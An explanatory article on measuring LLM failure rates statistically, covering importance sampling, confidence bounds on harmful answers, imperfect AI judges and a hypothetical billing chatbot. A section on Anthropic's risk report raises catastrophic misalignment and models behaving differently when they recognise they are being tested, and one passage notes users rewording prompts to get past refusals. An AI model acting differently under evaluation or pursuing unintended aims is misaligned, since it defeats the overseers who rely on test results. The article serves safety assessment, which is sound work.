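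Suppose one prompt makes up 1 in 1,000 of those users send, and the model fails on it 20% of the time and never fails on any other. F(x) is 0.2 for that prompt, but the pfd is only 0.0002. If a tester sends that prompt 1,000 times, they can estimate the 0.2 well but learn nothing about how often users send it. To estimate the pfd, they could instead send 1,000 prompts drawn from real use, once each, but they would have an 82% chance of seeing no failures.

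For a fixed number of runs, the pfd estimate is most precise when every run uses a new prompt, because repeating a prompt averages out only the randomness in the model's responses to that prompt. Repeats are useful for identifying dangerous prompts.

### One prompt, a hundred answers

Most safety benchmarks collect between one and three answers to each prompt. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) collected up to 100. The 90 prompts came from a public benchmark and covered 18 risk categories, including fraud and privacy violations. Four models answered them, and another language model judged the answers.

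To turn a failure probability p into a forecast for Q prompts, Broadwater uses a simple formula:

expected failures = Q × p

The table shows the results per 100,000 prompts for two of the models. The temperature, which controls how randomly the software chooses text, was set to zero, so the software should always have picked the most likely next fragment.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
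|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and unclear refusals | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| All of these and incoherent answers | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Gemma is worse under every definition, but the ratio varies more than fourfold depending on the definition. In a preliminary test, Gemma still failed about 5.5% of the time at a temperature of zero, compared with 7.6% at a temperature of 1.

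The expected number of failures is Q × p even if failures come in clusters, although Broadwater lists independence among the formula's assumptions. Independence affects how far the actual number may be from the expected number. If the expected number is one and failures are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure. Clustering can make that chance much smaller for the same expected number, because some days would have many failures and most would have none.

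The precision of the estimated failure rate, p, also depends on how failures are spread across prompts. GPT-OSS-20B failed in 7.8% of its 9,000 answers. If these were independent trials, the 95% interval would run from about 7.3% to 8.4%. But the answers came from only 90 prompts. If each prompt either always failed or never did, the result would amount to seven failures in 90 trials, and the interval would run from about 3% to 15%. The prompts are also all risky requests. If such requests make up one prompt in 1,000 in real use, they would cause about eight failures per 100,000 prompts instead of 7,821.

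Broadwater argues that benchmarks with few answers per prompt hide these failures. With three answers to each of the same 90 prompts, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. Under the study's own scoring rule, the results with 100 answers per prompt are equivalent to scores of about 0.876 and 0.924. But averaging three answers per prompt estimates the same quantity as averaging 100, and chance is very unlikely to explain gaps that large, so something other than the number of answers probably differed between the two evaluations.

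Sampling more answers to each prompt reveals more of the prompts that can fail. If each answer to a prompt has a 2% chance of being a failure, the chance of seeing no failures is 94% with three answers but only 13% with 100.

### Why one estimate can take ten million runs

Failure rates of several per cent are easy to measure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, are interested in models that are right 99.999% of the time. With ordinary sampling, estimating a failure rate p with a standard error of ε takes about p/ε² runs. For a rate of one in 100,000 and a standard error of a tenth of that:

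10^-5 / (10^-6)² = 10^7

In ten million runs, the model would fail about 100 times, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10 through chance. The estimated failure rate would be within 10% of the true rate only about two-thirds of the time. Raising that to 95% would take about 38 million runs.

Under the zero-failure rule, about 300,000 runs without a failure are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. But this is only an upper bound, and two models that both pass could still have failure rates that differ tenfold. To tell which model is more reliable, or whether an update has made one worse, a developer needs an estimate of the rate itself.

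### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing failure-prone inputs more often than they occur in use and then correcting for having done so. If P(x) is the probability of input x in real use and Q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure on x counts as P(x)/Q(x) of a failure:

estimate = (1/n) × sum over the n tests of f_i × P(x_i)/Q(x_i)

Here f_i is 1 if test i fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose that one question in 1,000 is hard, and that a model gets 10% of the hard questions wrong and all the others right. Its pfd is 0.0001. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the tester should expect one failure and has a 37% chance of seeing none.

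Now the tester uses hard questions for half of the runs. They are 500 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure on a hard question counts as 1/500 of a failure. The model gets about 500 of the 5,000 hard questions wrong, and the estimate is 500 × (1/500)/10,000, which is 0.0001 as before. Its standard error is about 4% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need more than five million runs to be as precise.

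The estimate may be unreliable if the tester is wrong about where the failures are. Suppose the model also fails on one easy question in 20,000, which raises the true pfd to 0.00015. There is a 78% chance that the model will answer all 5,000 easy questions in the test without a failure. The tester would then report about 0.0001 with a small standard error, and nothing in the results would show that a third of the risk is missing. If the model did fail on one easy question, that failure would count as almost two and triple the estimate.

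### Maths questions with changeable numbers

Kim and colleagues used this method on school maths problems. They used nine templates based on GSM8K, a public set of word problems, with variables in place of names and numbers. In one template, a fraction of a juggler's balls are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. Each template produces about 100,000 different questions. A formula gives the correct answer to each question, so the oracle is unusually reliable.

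The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered each question several times. Its most common answer counted as its response, and a tie counted as a failure.

To find the failure-prone questions, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method:

1. Start with all values of each variable equally likely, and test the model on a batch of random questions.
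2. Find which values appear in the questions that failed, weighting each failure as in importance sampling.
3. Shift the test distribution a tenth of the way towards those values, and repeat with a new batch.
4. After ten rounds, mix in the original distribution, so that every question can still appear.

The largest saving, a factor of 156 for Gemini on a template about harvesting fruit, was an outlier. Across 17 combinations of model and template, the median saving was a factor of about 4.6 and the second largest was 17, with the same mixing setting and the largest number of votes reported for each model. Gemini showed no saving on another template.

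The next table gives failure rates for three of the templates, with 16 votes per question.

| Template | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish lengths | 0.0614% | 0.0254% | 0.0328% |
| Dice | 7.21% | 2.55% | 0.335% |
| Popcorn | 4.47% | 0.371% | 2.59% |

On the fish template, all three models are right more than 99.9% of the time, so a benchmark of a few hundred questions could not distinguish them. But Qwen fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss, and the 99% intervals are far too narrow for chance to explain the difference. The ranking depends on the type of maths question. In the other rows, Gemini fails least often on the dice questions but about seven times as often as gpt-oss on the popcorn questions.

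The lowest measured failure rate was 0.017%, or about one failure in 5,900 questions, for gpt-oss on the fish template with 24 votes. That is higher than the one in 100,000 in the paper's title.

Kim and colleagues also measured the savings using stored answers. So that they would know the true rates, they collected 16 to 40 answers to every question and drew from those instead of running the models again. They reported only the settings in which 98 to 100 out of 100 intervals contained the true rate. An assessor who doesn't know the true rate can't make that check, and would find it harder to notice when missed failures had made an interval too narrow.

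### Systematic and random failures

The savings exist because failures cluster. On the juggling template, 82% of gpt-oss's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In one example, it calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a template about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the water part of the ratio was 1, and the model often unnecessarily converted cups to teaspoons.

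Voting across repeated attempts concentrates a model's failures on the questions it usually gets wrong. It makes these systematic failures almost certain, while nearly eliminating random failures, the occasional slips on questions the model usually gets right. Suppose a model gets one question wrong 10% of the time and another wrong 80% of the time, always with the same wrong answer, and that its attempts are independent. With 16 votes, it fails on the first question only about once in 16,000 times, but on the second more than 99.8% of the time.

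How much voting helps therefore shows how many of the failures were random. The table gives Qwen's failure rates on three templates.

| Template | 4 votes | 8 votes | 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar and water | 0.295% | 0.0741% | 0.0203% |
| Fish lengths | 0.150% | 0.0898% | 0.0614% |
| Fruit harvest | 0.440% | 0.350% | 0.308% |

Going from 4 to 16 votes removed 93% of the failures on the sugar questions but only 30% on the fruit questions, where most of the remaining failures are probably systematic. With enough votes, sampling no longer adds randomness, and the model behaves like a frozen image classifier. A probability is still necessary, because the pfd is then the share of real questions to which the model's settled response is wrong.

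Asking the model again helps with random failures but rarely with systematic ones. But developers can look for the cause of a systematic failure and try to fix it. Kim and colleagues suggest using the clusters as training data.

They expect the method to work less well without voting, because random failures would then blur the clusters. This is a limitation because many chatbots give users a single answer without a vote.

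### The Clopper-Pearson interval

For tests that simply pass or fail, the standard interval is the one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If x of n independent tests fail, its 95% limits are the failure probabilities p_L and p_U that satisfy:

P(x or more failures, if the true probability is p_L) = 0.025

P(x or fewer failures, if the true probability is p_U) = 0.025

Seeing so many failures would be surprising if the true probability were below p_L, and seeing so few would be surprising if it were above p_U. Statisticians call the interval from p_L to p_U exact because it uses the binomial distribution instead of a bell-curve approximation, so the interval contains the true probability at least 95% of the time. For 10 failures in 10,000 answers, the interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018.

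With no failures, p_L is zero and p_U is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is the zero-failure rule with the error probability split between the two ends. Kim and colleagues use the 99% version for models that never failed on a template, and report an upper limit of 0.00053%. That figure assumes a million independent trials, but the trials were drawn from stored answers to about 100,000 questions, and resampling them can't reveal a failure that isn't already there. If each question counted as one trial, the limit would be about ten times higher.

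### Adding up harmful answers

A lower bound of zero on the probability of failure is true of every model, so it doesn't help determine whether a very rare failure can happen. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) obtain a lower bound above zero by calculating probabilities instead of counting failures.

Multiplying the model's probabilities for each successive token, or fragment of text, gives the probability of one exact answer to the prompt. Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and add up their probabilities. Each run produces only one answer, so the sum doesn't count anything twice. The search finds only some of the harmful answers, so the sum is a lower bound on the total probability of a harmful answer.

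Suppose the search finds three harmful answers, with probabilities of 3, 2 and 1 in ten million. The probability of a harmful answer to that prompt is then at least 6 in ten million. This bound has no confidence level because it doesn't depend on random sampling. If the opening words of an answer are already harmful, the search doesn't extend them. It counts the probability of that opening once, which includes the probabilities of all possible continuations.

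The tree is far too large to search completely, so Nazeri and colleagues use patterns in the model's internal activity to guide the search towards harmful answers. If the guidance is poor, the bound will be low but still valid.

The method had a budget of 1,000 tokens per prompt. For one request for dangerous information, the highest lower bound for Llama 3.2 3B was about 6 in ten million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers, and its Clopper-Pearson interval ran from zero to 4.9%. For Phi-4 and a different request, no lower bound exceeded about 3 in 100 trillion. The sampling results look weak partly because 1,000 tokens allow so few complete answers. An upper limit of 26.4%, which appears several times in the Phi-4 results, corresponds to 12 answers with no failures.

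A lower bound can disprove a safety claim. If a developer claims that the model gives a harmful answer to this prompt less than once in ten million tries, a bound of 6 in ten million shows that the claim is false. But a lower bound can't prove a safety claim, because the harmful answers the search missed may have a much higher total probability than those it found. A bound of 3 in 100 trillion is as consistent with a true probability of 10% as with one of 3 in 100 trillion. To prove safety the same way, the search would have to find harmless answers whose probabilities add up to nearly one, and there are usually far too many ways to word a harmless answer for that to be feasible.

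The usefulness of the bound also depends on how accurately the oracle identifies harm. In most of the published experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. A refusal that used a listed word would also count, so strictly these are lower bounds on the probability that a listed word appears, not on the probability of harm.

### The same request in other words

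In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) also study fixed prompts, but they estimate the risk instead of bounding it. They first asked five models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always picked the most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

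Collecting 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, and importance sampling can reduce the number needed. Kim and colleagues change which questions the tester asks. Angell and colleagues instead alter the model's internal activity to weaken its tendency to refuse, then collect answers from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the altered model's probability. If the altered model gives an answer with probability 0.02 and the original with probability 0.000002, each occurrence counts as 0.0001.

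The estimates generally agreed with ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. This check works only for failures common enough to appear in the ordinary sample. The reference figures came from 10,000 answers per question, in which a one-in-10,000 failure appears once on average, and the comparison left out questions with no harmful answers in the sample. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which no sample of that size can confirm.

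Rewording a question had a much larger effect than these errors. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each question in 25 ways without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. For one question about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. If users chose among those 25 wordings equally often, the average probability would be at least 0.76% (0.19/25), about 8,000 times the figure for the original. So an accurate probability for a single wording may be a poor guide to the risk of the request.

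They then used some of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the others, and the predictions were good. But they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30% to make the prediction and 70% to check it. Each question had 25 versions, so nearly every question had versions in both groups. The test shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar questions, but it is weaker evidence for new questions.

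### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) attempt a longer extrapolation, from a few hundred test prompts to tens of thousands in use. They measure each test prompt's failure probability and look at how it rises among the prompts most likely to cause a failure.

Suppose the most dangerous 1% of prompts have failure probabilities of at least 10^-6, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes it will shrink by the same proportion with each further tenfold step. The threshold is then about 10^-2.7, or 0.002, for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 10^-1.8, or 0.017, for the worst in 100,000. In practice, the method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities instead of using two points, and it relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics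 that deals with maximums.

Such a forecast magnifies small errors. If the second threshold had been 10^-4.5, about a third of its actual value, the forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000 would have been 0.003, nearly six times lower.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, mainly with prompts seeking information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

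A simpler comparison method did worse, with an average error of 2.4 and forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. But a safety claim with 95% confidence needs a limit that is too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty ranges for their forecasts and list adding them as future work.

Most of their tests also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because it is quick to compute. The true probability of a harmful answer is higher, since many sentences can convey the same information. They also assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and acknowledge that this may not hold when people adapt their prompts to get past a model's refusals.

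For now, such forecasts are most useful for deciding what to investigate. A forecast that at least one of the next 100,000 prompts will probably produce a dangerous answer is a good reason to strengthen the safeguards before release, even if the estimated rate could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### A risk described as "low"

For some of the most serious risks, developers make their claims in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, had described the risk from the company's earlier models as "very low, but not fully negligible". The assessment has become less favourable, but readers can't tell by how much from these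 phrases alone.

The methods used for maths questions don't transfer easily to this risk. No one has a representative sample of the situations in which a model might cause a catastrophe, and no one can wait for 100 such failures to estimate the rate. A model might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its assessment, that models may do this more often than it believes. If so, its test results may not apply to real use.

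Anthropic's argument instead combines several claims, each with its own stated likelihood. For example, Anthropic considers undetected severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", based on four lines of evidence. It says two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely". Whether these four weaker judgements justify the stronger one depends on how independent the lines of evidence are. Suppose each line alone would cut the odds of misalignment to a third of their initial value. Four independent lines would cut them to 1/81 of that value, but if one blind spot affects all four, together they may reduce the odds little more than a single line would.

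METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the review, but made no redactions.

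Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. That reason will become weaker as models become more capable. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A numerical claim also treats the level of risk and the confidence in it separately, with a number for each.

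## A customer-support chatbot: which users, which judge and which version

Zhao imagines a company that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their bills. The chatbot is a language model that reads a summary of the customer's account and the company's policy documents. It can recommend passing a case to staff, but it cannot change the account. The company will accept a version of the chatbot for billing disputes only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure in one conversation is below 2.5%.

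The company, the chatbot and the 2.5% are hypothetical. Zhao proposes a programme of research in which separate methods deal with usage, wording, judging and dependence, and acknowledges that nobody has validated the methods in combination. The example is still useful because it shows what a claim about a language model service has to specify, and because an assessor can calculate how much extra testing most of the difficulties require.

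### The parts of the claim

The claim covers this company's customers, with their own mix of questions, languages and circumstances. Zhao also asks assessors to describe the people who judge the answers, because those judges may have different standards from the customers.

The company counts failures per conversation, since a customer may need several messages to settle one dispute. A chatbot that makes a serious error in one answer out of 200 would fail in about 2.5% of five-answer conversations if the errors were independent. A conversation can end with an answer, a referral to staff, the customer giving up, or a length limit, and the company has to decide how to score each ending. If a referral never counts as a failure, a chatbot that refers everyone to staff will pass, so the company also needs a limit on unnecessary referrals.

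Only failures at level 3 or above on a severity scale count. Zhao's examples of such failures are materially wrong advice about a bill, disclosure of private account information, and telling a customer that a dispute is resolved when it isn't. Awkward phrasing would score lower.

Safety concerns harm, so frequent harmless errors make a service unreliable but not unsafe. Suppose one chatbot needlessly refers a fifth of its customers to staff and reveals private information once in 100,000 conversations. Another almost never makes a needless referral but reveals private information once in 1,000 conversations. The first is much less reliable but much safer, yet a score that counted every error equally would rank the second higher.

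Some serious failures are also worse than others. A company might tolerate wrong advice in one conversation in 40, but it is unlikely to tolerate privacy breaches at that rate. If it set a separate limit of one privacy breach in 10,000 conversations, showing with 95% confidence that the chatbot met the limit would require almost 30,000 conversations without a breach, unless rare-event sampling could reduce that number. Even a very low average failure rate would not establish security, because attackers choose messages to get round the defences rather than following the operational profile.

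The 2.5% and the 95% are the two numbers that every such claim needs, and the version identifies the service that the evidence covers.

### From 119 conversations upwards

If the conversations are independent trials and the judge makes no mistakes, the zero-failure rule requires 119 conversations without a serious failure. If one conversation fails, the test requires 188 conversations in total.

The company has to choose between these plans before it starts testing. As with the reactor test, extending the test after a failure raises the risk of accepting a bad system, here from 5% to about 7.5%. A chatbot that fails in only 1% of conversations has a 30% chance of passing the shorter test and a 44% chance of passing the longer one.

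In Zhao's example, the estimated failure probability is 1.8% and its upper bound is 2.9%. The company should not accept the chatbot on this evidence, although the evidence doesn't show that the true probability is above 2.5%. About 12 failures in 670 conversations would give these figures. If the observed rate stayed at 1.8%, the company would need more than 1,400 conversations to bring the upper bound below 2.5%.

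### Conversations that fail together

Suppose the testers recruit a small number of users and collect ten conversations from each. A customer with an unusual contract may get wrong advice every time, so ten conversations with that customer provide less information than ten with different customers. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of conversations per user and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations with the same user. For a chatbot at the 2.5% limit, a correlation of 0.2 means that a user who has had one failed conversation has a 22% chance of failure in another. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, so the required number of conversations rises from 119 to about 334.

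The formula comes from the variance of an average, so it is only a rough guide for a record with no failures. Here it overestimates how many conversations are needed. If each user has a fixed failure rate and the correlation is 0.2, then 280 failure-free conversations are enough, however the rates are distributed among the users. Taking one conversation from each of 119 users requires fewer conversations, but it does not help if the failures have a common cause, such as an outdated policy document that the chatbot consults for everyone.

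Memory can also link outcomes. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of benchmark tasks without clearing the conversation between tasks. They analysed the results with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the conversation is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own success rates, and that the probabilities of moving between states after each task are fixed.

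For Claude's reasoning tasks and GPT-5.2's coding tasks, a statistical model with several states predicted later results better than one with a single state. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that assessors who ignore such dependence between results may be overconfident. However, the tasks arrived one benchmark after another, unlike real customers' questions, so the experiment does not show how strong the effect would be in billing conversations. The company can avoid this kind of dependence by clearing the chatbot's memory between conversations, both in testing and in real use.

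An assessor often doesn't know whether tests are dependent, let alone how strongly. Salako and Zhao (2022) extend conservative Bayesian inference to this situation in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. Their model has two unknowns, the probability of failure and the probability that one failure follows another. The assessor also gives a probability that failures cluster.

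*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example with 100,000 failure-free tests, in which the assessor starts out fairly confident that the failure probability is at most one in 100,000. The 99% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.000047 if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, but rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher, if the assessor allows a 0.35% chance of clustering.

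The same method gives striking results for the chatbot. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the failure probability is at most 0.5%, and gives a 1% chance to clustering. The guaranteed confidence that the failure probability is below 2.5% is:

| Failure-free conversations | Certain of independence | 1% chance of clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 119 | 99.0% | 97.2% |
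| 500 | almost 100% | 88% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 38% |

With a 3% chance of clustering, the guaranteed confidence peaks at about 94% and never reaches the required 95%.

Confidence falls because the worst case includes perfect dependence, in which the chatbot either passes every conversation or fails every one. With perfect dependence, a chatbot with a 2.5% failure probability has a 97.5% chance of passing a test of any length. A good chatbot with a 0.5% failure probability and independent outcomes has less than a 1% chance of completing 1,000 conversations without failure. In a long enough test, the first chatbot is therefore more likely than the good one to produce a clean record.

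The chatbot has not become worse, but as with the driving monitor, a very long clean record may only mean that the tests were easy. Salako and Zhao add that the oracle, here the judge, may have missed failures. The company could test the judge by adding known failures to the conversations it receives. A few real failures can also help, because a record with both successes and failures rules out perfect dependence. The guaranteed confidence can then rise towards certainty, though only after much more testing.

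### An AI judge that makes mistakes

Experts can read 119 conversations, but companies often use a second language model as the judge because it is cheaper. Suppose that judge misses 30% of serious failures and raises no false alarms. If the chatbot's true failure rate is exactly at the 2.5% limit, the judge will detect failures in 0.7 × 2.5%, or 1.75%, of conversations. The zero-failure rule then requires 170 conversations instead of 119. If each user also contributed ten conversations, correcting for both problems could raise the requirement to about 480.

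The figure of 170 holds only if the company knows the judge's miss rate exactly. Suppose the 30% comes from a check in which the judge missed 15 of 50 known failures. The true miss rate could then be as high as 45%. If the company splits its 5% risk of error equally between the miss rate and the chatbot's failure rate, it needs 265 failure-free conversations.

False alarms do more damage. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the fraction of conversations that an imperfect judge will flag when the service is exactly at the limit:

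flagged fraction = false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × limit

With a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the judge flags about 6.6% of conversations with a chatbot at the 2.5% limit and 5% of conversations with a perfect one. The company has to tell these two rates apart while estimating the judge's error rates from a limited number of expert labels. Feng and colleagues lower the pass mark to allow for the extra uncertainty from those estimates.

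They also prove when, for large samples, this approach is better than using the expert labels alone. If a chatbot fails in 1% of conversations, a judge that never raises a false alarm must detect more than 86% of serious failures to be worth using, and one that detects every failure must raise false alarms in no more than about 1% of good conversations. So the judge that misses 30% of failures doesn't help here. Experts would find too few failures among randomly chosen conversations to measure its miss rate well.

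In experiments with toxic-comment classifiers and a small chatbot, Feng and colleagues found that good judges made it easier to accept a safe model, but expert labels alone could work better when the judges were poor. Changing the judge's instructions changed its error rates, so the instructions are part of the measuring procedure. Feng and colleagues warn that the method's bell-curve approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures, which matter most in a safety claim.

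*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two kinds of data, a few expert labels and many judge labels, to estimate the failure rate itself. Both methods treat the experts as correct. But Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which people missed some of the errors in language models' answers, particularly on difficult questions. AI judges also have known biases, such as favouring longer answers or answers that resemble their own. Two judges with the same bias can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

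### Which customers, and in what words

The same chatbot can be below the 2.5% limit for one mix of questions and above it for another. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses real test scores to show how much the mix can matter. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice high-school reading questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The table shows what each model's overall score would be for three groups of users.

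| Share of BoolQ and RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 50% and 50% | 73.1% | 87.0% |
| 10% and 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

The two models are almost equally reliable for the first group of users, but GPT-4o is wrong more than two and a half times as often as the other model for the last group. The mixes are illustrative rather than measured from real users, and both models are old.

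The method, called HIP-LLM, divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into narrower subdomains. It assumes that success rates within a domain vary around a common average, so results in one subdomain also inform the estimates for the others. If the company had tested only five disputes in German but 500 in English, the English results would make the German estimate more stable. This helps when the subdomains are alike, but it could hide a weakness that only German speakers encounter.

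HIP-LLM also lets the assessor state prior beliefs as ranges. Suppose a model succeeds on three tasks out of ten, and the assessor's prior counts as one to three extra successes and one to three extra failures. The estimated success rate then lies between 4/14 and 6/14, or 29% and 43%. The paper gives 31% to 38% for the equivalent coin-tossing example, which is too narrow. The method reports the whole range. It then weights the subdomains by their share of use, and can estimate the probability that the model will succeed on all of the next several tasks.

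Some of the published results need checking. The table of scores puts GPT-4o far below the three other models on RACE-H, but the description of the plotted results ranks it second. In simulations with large samples, two of the ranges for HIP-LLM's median estimate lie entirely below the 90% intervals that should contain them. These problems are a reason not to rely on the detailed comparisons between models, though they do not affect the arithmetic of the mixes. HIP-LLM also assumes that the model starts each task with no memory of earlier ones.

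A test with the correct mix of questions may still give the wrong failure probability, because customers ask the same question in different words. Zhao proposes two distributions, one for how often each question arises and another for how customers phrase it. Suppose 80% of customers ask a question in plain words and the chatbot fails 0.5% of the time, while the other 20% paste in part of their bill and it fails 10% of the time. The failure probability for that question is 2.4%, but a test that used only the plain wording would give 0.5%.

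Such differences can be large. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning altered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. That figure compares extreme formats for an old model, and it doesn't show how often real users would meet the bad ones. To find out, the company needs examples of how its customers write. Paraphrases from another model are not a substitute, since some may change the question and others may be phrasings that no customer would use. If the test conversations are a random sample of real ones, they already include this variation, so the assessor should not add it again.

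### How long the claim lasts

Three kinds of change can void the claim, and they call for different remedies.

| What changes | Examples | The least the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| The service | The model, its instructions, the sampling settings, the document search, the filters | Collect and judge new conversations |
| The use | New customers, products or languages | Reweight the old results, or collect new conversations if the old ones don't cover the new use |
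| The judging | A new severity scale, judge model or group of reviewers | Judge the stored conversations again |

Reweighting works only if the company recorded the type of each conversation and tested enough of every type, including every language its users write in.

A change in the service is the most expensive to deal with and may be the hardest to notice. If a company rents its language model from a supplier, the model may change while the company's own software stays the same. Zhao cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. As with driverless cars, results from an earlier version can support a weaker claim about the next one if the company has good reason to think the new version is no worse.

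As with the reactor software, repeated testing will eventually let a bad version through by chance. At 95% confidence, a company that tests 14 versions, each right at the limit, is more likely than not to accept at least one.

Zhao suggests light monitoring between larger tests to avoid a full test after every small change, with a review date and a list of changes that require earlier reassessment. For example, experts could read 50 randomly chosen conversations a week and raise an alarm if three or more contain a serious failure. If the failure rate rose from 1% to 5%, this rule would take about two weeks on average to detect it. But if the rate stayed at 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year would still be about 50%, so the company should decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. It could begin a new test of 119 conversations while staff check the chatbot's answers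 before customers see them.
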